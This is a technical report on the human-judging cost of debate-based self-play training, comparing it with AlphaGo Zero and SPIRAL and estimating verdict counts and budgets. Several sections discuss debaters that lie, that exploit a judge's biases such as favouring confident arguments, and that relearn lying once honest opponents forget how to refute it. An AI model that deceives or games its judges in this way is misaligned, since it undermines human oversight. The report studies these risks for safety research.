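# Self-play training with a human judge: how much human judgement it needs

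## What is self-play with a human judge, and what counts as a sample?

Self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against a copy or an earlier version of itself. It produced programs that play Go and chess better than any person. In those games the rules determine who won, and a computer can apply them to millions of games with very little computation. Since 2018 researchers have tried to extend the method to questions that no fixed rules can settle, such as whether a piece of advice is sound or a research plan is worth following. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question and a person decides which of them argued better. Each decision takes some of that person's time, and it is still unclear how many decisions the training would need and how far something that takes less human time could replace them.

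### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. An agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The rule by which the agent chooses its next action is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

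where $s_0$ is the starting situation, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward function. For a language model the actions are pieces of text, and the policy is the model itself. Training makes text that earned a high reward more probable and text that earned a low one less so.

In self-play, the environment contains a second player controlled by the same policy or an older version of it. In Murphy's example, one language model plays both an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out an unsafe reply, and a defender, which answers them. The two roles differ only in their instructions. A separate, frozen model scores the replies, so no person takes part. Like Go, this game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss.

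The natural goal of training in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. An opponent can exploit a player who favours one side, so at the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails at random with equal odds. Self-play does not always reach this equilibrium. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that when each player trains only against the latest version of the other, play in this game oscillates and never converges.

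### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. It has five steps:

1. Both agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
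5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent aims to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. After training, a user needs only the first two steps, which end with the agent's answer, and can skip the debate. The system therefore needs human verdicts only during training.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. The first agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The judge can't easily assess this answer alone, because there may be a better place the judge hasn't thought of. The second agent, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. If the judge could reliably compare any two destinations, the debate could end here, and Alice would have to open with the best one, because Bob could beat any other answer by naming somewhere better. But the judge may have missed a flaw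 in Bali, so Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii partway through, because switching concedes that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

The debate leaves out nearly everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up on the human side of the proposal, describes another way it could go. The agent for Alaska objects that Bali is too hot, hears that the traveller prefers heat to cold, replies that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and loses when the other agent points out that it is January. If the agent for Alaska is a strong player and chose the passport argument as its best chance, the failure of that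 argument is evidence that the agent's other arguments would have failed too. A short debate can therefore be informative about a very large tree of possible arguments, because strong players chose the one path the judge sees.

This all depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, the opponent, a copy of the same model, should be strong enough to refute a false statement, and it gains by doing so because the game is zero-sum. The judge then awards it the win. Lying therefore loses more often than it wins, training makes it rarer, and at a Nash equilibrium both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Each agent picks its own answer, so neither is assigned a false position to defend. Self-play also helps in practice because the opponent is always of about the right strength, weak at first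 and harder to beat as training goes on.

Irving and colleagues point to several gaps in the argument. They knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play converges to optimal play, and they describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The judge may also be at fault, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debater can win games by exploiting this habit. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore restates the central claim, that optimal play in debate results in true, useful answers, as a hypothesis to test in experiments. It also suggests, only as an intuition, that debate may strengthen a judge's reasoning above some threshold of judging ability and amplify the judge's errors below it.

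### Games and verdicts

In Go, the rules determine the result of a finished game, so the number of games equals the number of results, and researchers call either one a sample. With a human judge, the two counts differ. A developer can run as many games as the computing budget allows, but verdicts are scarcer because they depend on how many people are available and for how many hours.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, imitated debate training without updating a model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which makes 50,000 complete debates. Generating them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $500 per question, or a cent per debate, helped by the fact that debates share their openings. An AI judge scored them for about $3. A person who spent five minutes on each debate would need more than 4,000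 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to judge the debates for a single question.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) makes the usual argument that a human in the loop sharply reduces the training data developers can collect, so debate needs to be much more sample-efficient than self-play needed to be in Go or StarCraft. The scarce data are verdicts, since debaters can keep playing for as long as the computers run, but a game gives them no reward to learn from until a person or some substitute judges it.

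Label efficiency is how much a system improves per human verdict (a human judgement in training data is commonly called a "label"). Game efficiency is how much it improves per game played, no matter who or what judges it.

A method can need few human verdicts but many games, or the reverse. For example, two methods might each raise the share of questions a policy answers correctly from 60% to 70%. Method A collects 1,000 human verdicts, trains a model to predict them, and uses that model to judge a million games. Method B runs only 20,000 games and has a person judge every one.

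| | Human verdicts | Games played | Points gained per 1,000 verdicts | Points gained per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Method B | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Method A is 20 times as label-efficient as Method B, but B is 50 times as game-efficient as A. Which method is better depends on the prices of games and verdicts. If a game costs one cent and a verdict costs ten dollars, A costs $20,000 and B about $200,000, excluding the small cost of running the predictor. At that game price, B is cheaper only if a verdict costs less than about 52 cents. Expert verdicts on difficult questions cost more than that, so label efficiency matters more in the rest of this report.

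Both measures are rough. The first ten points of improvement usually come more easily than the last ten, so comparisons are fair only over the same range of improvement. Counting verdicts also leaves out how long each one takes. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest playing two debates on each question so that each agent goes first once, but they note that the judge must then consider twice as much for one verdict.

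Theorists already count human feedback separately from interaction with the environment. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses agents that learn from human comparisons, and its algorithm separates acting in the environment from asking people for feedback. The recorded behaviour can then be used to learn many different reward functions, and the algorithm needs fewer human comparisons than earlier methods. *UBP2* (2026), a more recent method for the same kind of learning, also treats efficient use of human feedback and efficient use of interactions as distinct problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) makes a similar separation within debate. The debaters rely on their own predictions of what a human would say, and only the verifier, the party that checks the debate, puts questions to actual people. The amount of human judgement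 used in training therefore equals the number of questions the verifier asks, however much computing the debaters use.

Existing ways of training language models differ mainly in who or what judges the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy then trains to score well with the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the answers instead of people. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, and the policy gets a reward only if the answer passes.

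RLVR is the method most similar to self-play in Go, because a checker scores the outputs just as the rules of Go determine the winner. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) attributes its appeal partly to how expensive human preferences are to collect. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that RLVR applies only to outputs that a program or tool can verify objectively, and that even then the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. Debate is meant for questions that can't be verified this way, so its designers could not avoid relying on human judgement.

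### The 2018 proposal for saving human time

In a list of ways in which their basic game is too simple, Irving and colleagues write that human time is expensive and that there may not be enough of it to judge every debate. They propose training a model to predict the human's verdict, a technique that Christiano and others had published the year before. The model would judge most debates, and people would judge the rest. They expected the model to need less training data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model would not have to be as capable as the agents it judges. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for a general audience, expresses the broader hope that debate might make capturing people's goals take fewer samples than learning to perform a task well.

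This is a hypothesis, and the 2018 paper does not test it. Its only machine-learning experiment used an image classifier as the judge and involved no human verdicts on debates. A task that is easier for people also doesn't necessarily need less training data. People recognise a cat at a glance, but image classifiers learned to do so from large collections of labelled photographs. A task can be easy for a person because of a lifetime of background knowledge, which a predictor must get from the verdicts it is trained on or from earlier training on text. The debates will also change as the agents improve. They will produce arguments unlike those in the predictor's training data, including some that win only because the predictor misjudges them.

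Debate might not be competitive even if a model could learn to predict the human judge from few verdicts. Irving and colleagues concede that self-play in a simulated world, with little connection to human goals, could generate training data much faster than any process that has to consult people, and that debate may struggle to keep up even with models of human judges. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also mentions using such models, but warns that they could introduce new safety problems.

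Irving and colleagues propose checking the predictor directly by showing the same debate to it and to a person, then comparing their verdicts. The hypothesis gains support if the two still agree on debates from late in training after only a modest number of human verdicts. If they agree only while people keep supplying many fresh verdicts, the predictor no longer reduces the amount of human judgement needed.

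## Why does self-play work in games, and what changes when a human decides who won?

Irving and colleagues suggest that a game of Go can serve as a debate. If an amateur doubts a move that a strong program recommends, they can ask a copy of the program for the best countermove, then ask for a reply to that one, and continue until the game ends. Counting the score then shows who was right, even to someone who understood none of the moves. Self-play training relies on that count, which is always correct and takes almost no time or effort. A person judging a debate can be wrong, and reaching a verdict takes more time and effort.

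### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

AlphaGo Zero, a program built by the company DeepMind, learned Go entirely from games against itself, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

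where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every possible move, $v$ is an estimate of who will win, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which consists of 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network estimates who is winning there, and the search adds that estimate to the record of every move on the path.
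2. The program picks a move according to how often the simulations tried it.
3. Both sides play this way until both pass, one resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves.
4. The rules determine the winner. The program stores the result $z$, which is $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, with every position in the game.
5. The network's parameters change so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search and its estimate $v$ comes closer to $z$.

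Within a simulation, the search always takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average of the estimates collected so far for that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it at the start, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high $P$ and a low $N$. It shrinks each time the move is tried, so the search begins broadly and then concentrates on the moves with the best results.

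Step 5 adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list of move probabilities from the search. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's moves and the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small.

The loop improves play because the search usually finds much better moves than the network does alone. In the final program, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. By copying the search, the network learns to find immediately what had taken 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from a better network. The results of finished games help correct the network's estimates of who is winning.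 Most simulations end on those estimates, so without real results, an error in them could reinforce itself.

A program that learns from the results of its games can surpass human experts. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

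In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method, which they called AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with 800 simulations per move.

| Program | Game | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Go | 4.9 million | about 3 days |
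| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | about 40 days |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

The chess run produced more than 1,300 finished games per second on 5,000 specialised chips. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so each new game required tens of millions of results of its own. Debate would need a single policy that can argue about any question.

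### What a human judge changes

AlphaGo Zero never received a wrong result, because DeepMind scored its games with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final board a definite score. Human scoring rules for Go are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. A debate has no equivalent scoring rule, so the human judge will sometimes pick the wrong winner.

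How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Suppose the judge errs at random with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the debaters say. The deserving side's expected reward falls from $1$ to $1 - 2\varepsilon$. If the players are nearly even, training needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many verdicts to detect the same difference between two strategies. With an error rate of 20%, that is 2.8 times as many. More verdicts can make up for random errors, but not for errors that follow a pattern. If a judge tends to believe whoever sounds more confident, more verdicts only train the debaters further to sound confident.

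A reward for winning also encourages gambling. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight that will probably worsen the final score but could win the game. Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to take similar risks, and a misleading claim could be one of them. A judge who scored each debater between $-1$ and $1$ would discourage this, but would have to supply more information than a choice of winner.

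Automatic scoring also makes it practical to train on results that carry little information. AlphaGo Zero gets one number per game and attaches it to every position, whether the moves were good or bad, so the network learns which positions were favourable only by averaging over huge numbers of games. A verdict on a long debate carries just as little information and takes a person minutes to reach. Asking the judge to mark each statement would provide more, but Irving and colleagues doubt that people could do it reliably. They observe that an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but can hardly say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in view.

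The search also needs a simulator to compute exactly what the board would look like after a move. Debate can be partly simulated, because adding a sentence to a transcript has no hidden effects and a debater can predict the reply fairly well when its opponent is a copy of itself. But no program can compute the outcome, since it depends on a person's reaction. Like AlphaGo Zero, a debater could learn to estimate the outcome from an unfinished exchange, but it would have to learn from real verdicts. Simulation also can't reveal facts that are outside the transcript. In the vacation debate, for example, it can't reveal how long an expedited passport takes.

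There are far more possible statements than possible moves in a board game. AlphaGo Zero's network assigns probabilities to 362 moves, and AlphaZero's to 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. The software then removes the illegal ones. A 20-word statement using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of $10^{80}$ sequences. A language model trained on human writing puts most of its probability on sensible sentences, so a search can sample a few dozen candidates, as Arcadia Alignment did. But no rule removes false statements the way the software removes illegal chess moves. Some statements will also persuade the judge for bad reasons, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them.

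Self-play can work without a short list of moves. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five act in real time and each sees only part of the map. But software still decided who won each match, so this success doesn't show that self-play works with a fallible or expensive judge.

Of the conditions that help self-play work, an evenly matched opponent is the least affected by using a human judge, since two debaters can share the same parameters whoever judges them. Speaking order can still favour one of them. Irving and colleagues consider having both debaters write their statements at the same time. They also consider compensating the disadvantaged debater with points, as Go does for the second player (komi), though it's unclear how to get a score from a judge that is fine enough to adjust. A harder problem is that the debaters are matched to each other but not to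 the judge. A person who can follow early debates may be out of their depth by the end of training, when both sides argue far better than any human, whereas the rules of Go work equally well for beginners and superhuman players.

### Cycles and old opponents

AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly, with none of the oscillation or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led DeepMind to expect. As a safeguard, after every 1,000 training steps the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it took over the production of training games only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports similar performance in every independent run, so the test was apparently not needed to keep training stable. That is fortunate for debate, because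 a human judge would have to decide every test game, and in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run the test alone would have taken about 280,000 games.

Debate may be more prone than Go to the cycle that Irving and colleagues fear, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and lying then returns. A Go program keeps practising against bad moves because its search tries them even when nobody plays them. A debater trained only on finished debates between honest players would get no comparable practice. When a debater started lying again, its opponent would fail to refute the lies and the judge would reward them. Training would then make lying more common until the opponent relearned how to answer.

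One countermeasure is to save versions of the agent from different stages of training and have the current one play some of its games against this pool. If the pool still contains liars, the agent keeps practising refutation. The first AlphaGo trained against such a pool, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not. Irving and colleagues call the technique sometimes effective but not guaranteed to work. If people judge the games and a fifth of them are against old versions, a fifth of the verdicts go to preserving skills that the debaters already had.

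Training in which the debaters never lie can also mislead developers, because they don't learn whether the opponent and the judge would catch a lie. Developers could test this by occasionally instructing one side to defend a false answer, but that would require even more verdicts.

### The MNIST experiment

The machine-learning experiment in the 2018 debate proposal shows how quickly a search can exploit a judge's weaknesses. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two players see a whole image that is hidden from the judge. Each player names a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and then they take turns revealing one bright pixel at a time. After six pixels, the judge decides which of the two digits fits better. The players can't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one can choose pixels that mislead.

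Irving and colleagues trained the judge, an image classifier, on six randomly chosen bright pixels per image before the debates and then left it unchanged. It classifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from random pixels, while the honest player wins the debate on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels is 48.2% and the honest player wins on 85.2% of the images.

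Making the liar name a digit in advance accounts for much of this. When the liar could win through any wrong guess by the judge, it could adapt its lie to the pixels already shown, and the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. Part of the gain over random pixels may also come from having someone who knows the image choose them. The experiment didn't test a single honest player picking all six pixels, so it can't separate this effect from that of the contest.

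In most of the remaining errors, the lying player convinced the judge that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players may reveal only bright pixels, and the best evidence against an 8 is often a dark spot where an 8 would have a line. A strong opponent found this weakness and used it repeatedly, even though the judge's errors on random pixels showed no obvious pattern.

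Neither player learned anything during the experiment. They chose their moves by tree search alone, with 10,000 simulations per move, and the judge scored the final position of each one. To find the liar's best option, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and repeated each with three random seeds, which makes 27 games per image. The number of judge calls per image is therefore

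$$27 \text{ games} \times 6 \text{ moves} \times 10{,}000 \text{ simulations} = 1{,}620{,}000$$

for one playing order. The 88.9% averages over both orders, so the total doubles if each order needed its own 27 games.

Reusing answers would considerably reduce the number of calls. The classifier scores all ten digits at once, so one call on a given set of pixels could serve all nine lies. On the last move there are fewer than 784 pixels left to choose from, so most of the 10,000 simulations must repeat an earlier one. But even if reuse removed 99% of the calls, a person who took one second for each remaining call would need 4.5 hours per image, compared with 450 hours without reuse. Hiring more judges would not reduce the time proportionally, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones.

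A human therefore can't act as the judge during the search, but could still decide finished games. AlphaGo Zero's search relies mostly on the network's estimates, and each self-play game adds one result to the training data. With this approach, a six-pixel game would need one human verdict, compared with the 60,000 judge calls made by the MNIST search. This reduction depends on good estimates, which come from training on the results of earlier games.

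Irving and colleagues built a version for people, a website where two human debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, and each can reveal one pixel to the judge. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win, and the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to think. A person can judge this game easily because it contains a few sentences of argument and requires one decision. The games produced no formal data, and no AI system was trained on the verdicts.

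### Language games with a rule for winning

Players can use words while a program still decides the result. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker called Kuhn Poker, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. One model played both sides. At each turn it wrote its reasoning and then a move, and at the end of the game software awarded $1$, $0$ or $-1$.

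Training used 51,200 samples (400 steps of 128 each), about a hundredth of the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. The comparison is loose because these games are far simpler than Go and the models had already learned a lot from text. Still, it suggests that a system that starts from a language model may need far fewer game results than one that starts from random moves.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning that were not used in training. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after self-play. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7%. The gains were much smaller for models that had already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model distilled from the reasoning system DeepSeek-R1 went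 from 60.4% to 61.8%. Unlike AlphaZero's networks, these models improved at kinds of task they had not practised in self-play, but much of the improvement may reflect ability that further training would have brought out anyway.

Improvement was smallest in negotiation, the game that depends most on language. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed opponent, the win rate of the model trained on all three games rose from 17.5% to 54.3% in tic-tac-toe, from 21.5% to 53.9% in poker, and from 15.6% to 33.2% in negotiation. Three games are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect success in board games to carry over fully to persuasion.

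The experiment also supports the idea that self-play supplies a suitable opponent. Models trained against a random player failed to improve. Models trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but their progress levelled off once they had found strategies that exploited that opponent. The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of continued learning, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half, so the benchmark scores are better evidence. Debate training would have the same problem, because two copies of a debater each win half their games whether they are becoming more truthful or merely more persuasive. Developers would need questions with known answers to tell the difference.

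SPIRAL had a stability problem of its own. Without a correction for each player's role, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%. The cause, according to Liu and colleagues, was noise in the training signal, since one model was being pushed towards opposite goals in games that favour one side. Their remedy keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the reward for each game $G$ and role $p$, and trains on the difference

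$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

where $R_p$ is the reward that player $p$ received. If the first player in a game averages $0.2$, a win counts as $0.8$ and a loss as $-1.2$, so the model gets less credit for winning from the better seat. The same correction should help in debate if a judge tends to favour whoever speaks last. It can't remove a preference for confident or flattering arguments, because that depends on what a debater says and not on which role it has.

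### Conventions that people don't share

Debate, Go and all the games in SPIRAL have two players with opposed interests. In such games, no opponent can exploit a player who finds an equilibrium strategy. If the game is also symmetric, that player will at least break even on average, whether the opponent is a copy of itself or a person with a completely different style. Self-play training therefore doesn't need to account for how people play.

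This protection disappears when players benefit from cooperating. Two self-driving cars that trained only with each other might learn to drive on the left or on the right. Either habit would work perfectly between them, but only driving on the right works in Paris. Nothing in self-play favours the human convention.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, has many conventions of this kind. Agents that learned it by self-play without human data developed conventions that human partners didn't share, so playing well with copies of themselves didn't guarantee playing well with people. Liu and colleagues describe Cicero, the best-known Diplomacy program, as reaching human-level play by combining a language model with a separate planning algorithm. The language model supplies knowledge of how people talk, which an agent can't work out from the rules.

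Debaters compete with each other, but each must also communicate with the judge, which depends on shared conventions. Human usage determines what counts as a concession, how much confidence "probably" expresses, and whether silence on a point means agreement. If the debaters trained for a long time with only a program as judge, they and the program could settle into usages that people would misread. A language model starts with human usage, which should slow this drift, but training to win the program's verdicts doesn't reward the model for keeping to that usage. Human verdicts are therefore needed both to establish who was right and to keep the arguments intelligible to people. A single batch of verdicts collected at the start of training can't keep debates intelligible much later.

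## How many human verdicts would training need?

Debaters need human verdicts throughout training, so the total could be very large. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, nobody could rule out needing millions to tens of millions of short interactions, such as answering questions and judging debates, from thousands to tens of thousands of people. In a 2018 talk on the same research, the philosopher Amanda Askell gave the same range after listing what other systems had used: thousands of images for a simple image classifier, nearly five million games for AlphaGo Zero, and 180 years of Dota 2 play per day for OpenAI Five. The range therefore rests on an analogy with those systems. A closer estimate has to start from how much a debater can learn from a single verdict.

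### Information in a verdict

A choice between two debaters carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin, and only if both results were equally likely beforehand. If one debater wins 90% of the time, the average verdict carries 0.47 bits because most results are predictable. Self-play helps because evenly matched debaters each win about half their games.

That bit tells the developer which side the judge preferred, and only part of it concerns the truth. If a judge is right with probability $p$, and each debater is equally likely to be the one defending the correct answer, a verdict carries

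$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which answer is correct. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, this is 0.19 bits. For one who is right 60% of the time, it is 0.03. One verdict from a perfect judge is therefore worth about five from the first judge and 34 from the second.

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges may be better than one judge. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. The majority verdict provides 0.37 bits of information about the truth, or 0.12 per judge, while a judge working alone on a separate debate provides 0.19. Voting is useful when a particular verdict has to be right, as in a test set, but for training, the same hours produce more information if each judge takes a separate debate.

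A verdict also provides little information for the amount of text it judges. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes this point about reasoning models, which may write more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before a checker marks the answer right or wrong. Training then gains less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it gets a signal from every token. Each token can provide up to 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

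Reinforcement learning works, even though these figures suggest it barely should. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) rejects one possible explanation, that the text produced during reinforcement learning is unusually good training data, because training a model to imitate that text does not make learning orders of magnitude more efficient. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* suggests a different explanation. In reinforcement learning, LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters, matched training of the whole model even when the added set was very small, so the model apparently had little new information to store. A pretrained model may already have most of the necessary skills, in which case the reward only has to make it use them more often. A few thousand bits might be enough for that, but they could hardly teach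 a model an entirely new subject.

### Detecting an improvement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new debater is better than the old one. The two debate each other, and judges pick the winners. If the new debater really wins a fraction $q$ of the debates, the number of verdicts needed to show that it wins more than half is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

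The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal debaters and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For $q = 0.55$, the formula gives about 780 verdicts. Random errors by the judge pull the observed win rate towards 50%, which makes the difference harder to detect. The table shows this effect for a new debater that would win 55% of its debates if the judge made no random errors.

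| Judge's random error rate | Observed win rate | Verdicts needed | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 780 | 200 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 3,100 | 780 |
| 40% | 51% | 19,600 | 4,900 |

AlphaGo Zero's promotion test was looser than this. It used 400 games and a threshold of 55%, so a network whose true win rate was 55% would have passed only about half the time. DeepMind could accept that because playing another 400 games took almost no effort.

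Training doesn't need this much certainty at every step. An update based on a handful of verdicts may make the debater worse, but if updates help more often than they hurt, the debater still improves over time. The 780 verdicts are for measuring one modest improvement, and a developer must collect them separately from the verdicts used in training.

### One verdict for many statements

A verdict applies to a whole debate, but training requires knowing which statements to make more probable, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a debater improves ten of its statements slightly, and together they raise its win rate from 50% to 55%, with each contributing half a percentage point. The number of verdicts needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one statement's contribution would take about 78,000 verdicts, 100 times as many as detecting the combined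 effect. The same verdicts can serve for all ten statements if the debater varies them independently.

AlphaGo Zero had the same problem but avoided much of it. Its shorter training run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 290 positions for every finished game. For each position, the search also produced better move probabilities for the network to copy, so the network learned from more than the game result. A debater has no equivalent to copy unless it can already predict what the judge will think.

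Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used extra verdicts to assign credit. They trained a language model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read, with another language model as the judge. Each debate had two turns, and one of the debaters was the target of training. It proceeded as follows:

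1. In the first turn, the target wrote two versions of its speech, and its opponent wrote one. This made two alternative debates.
2. In the second turn, the target again wrote two versions in each alternative, which made four complete debates.
3. The judge gave its confidence in the target's side for all four.
4. A second-turn speech received the score of the one debate it appeared in. A first-turn speech received the average of two.

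The result is three pairs of speeches. Both speeches in a pair were written in the same situation, so the difference in their scores reflects the speeches more than the rest of the debate. Those three comparisons take four verdicts, and the number of verdicts doubles with each additional turn. A debate with five turns would need 32 verdicts, or eight hours of a person's time at 15 minutes per verdict.

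### A budget in hours

Fifteen minutes is a realistic estimate of the time a person needs to judge a serious debate. When OpenAI staff held informal expert debates for *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the limit was 3,000 words, and judges were told to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. Reading 3,000 words at 250 words a minute takes 12 minutes.

Arnesen and colleagues trained in two iterations, each with 1,252 questions, two rounds per question and four judged debates per round. An AI judge gave all 20,032 verdicts. They had trained that judge using 1,611 verdicts that people gave in earlier experiments. The table shows what these verdicts, and those used for AlphaGo Zero, would cost if a person spent 15 minutes on each. The assumed hourly rates are $20 for a general annotator and $100 for a specialist.

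| | Verdicts | Hours | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts behind the judge of Arnesen and colleagues | 1,611 | 400 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Debate training by Arnesen and colleagues | 20,032 | 5,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | 4.9 million | 1.2 million | $25 million | $123 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, longer run | 29 million | 7.3 million | $145 million | $725 million |

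Testing the models would require more verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues ran a tournament in which every model debated every other, and each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides. With their 433 test questions, one pairing would take 866 verdicts. A tournament among five versions has ten pairings, so it would take 8,660 verdicts and about 2,200 hours of judging, almost half as long as judging the training debates.

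The shorter AlphaGo Zero run used about 245 times as many results as the debate training. This is probably mostly because AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and became stronger than any person, whereas the debater started from a pretrained language model and improved modestly. The debater had also learned to imitate 2,574 debate speeches before its first verdict, 564 of them from debates between people.

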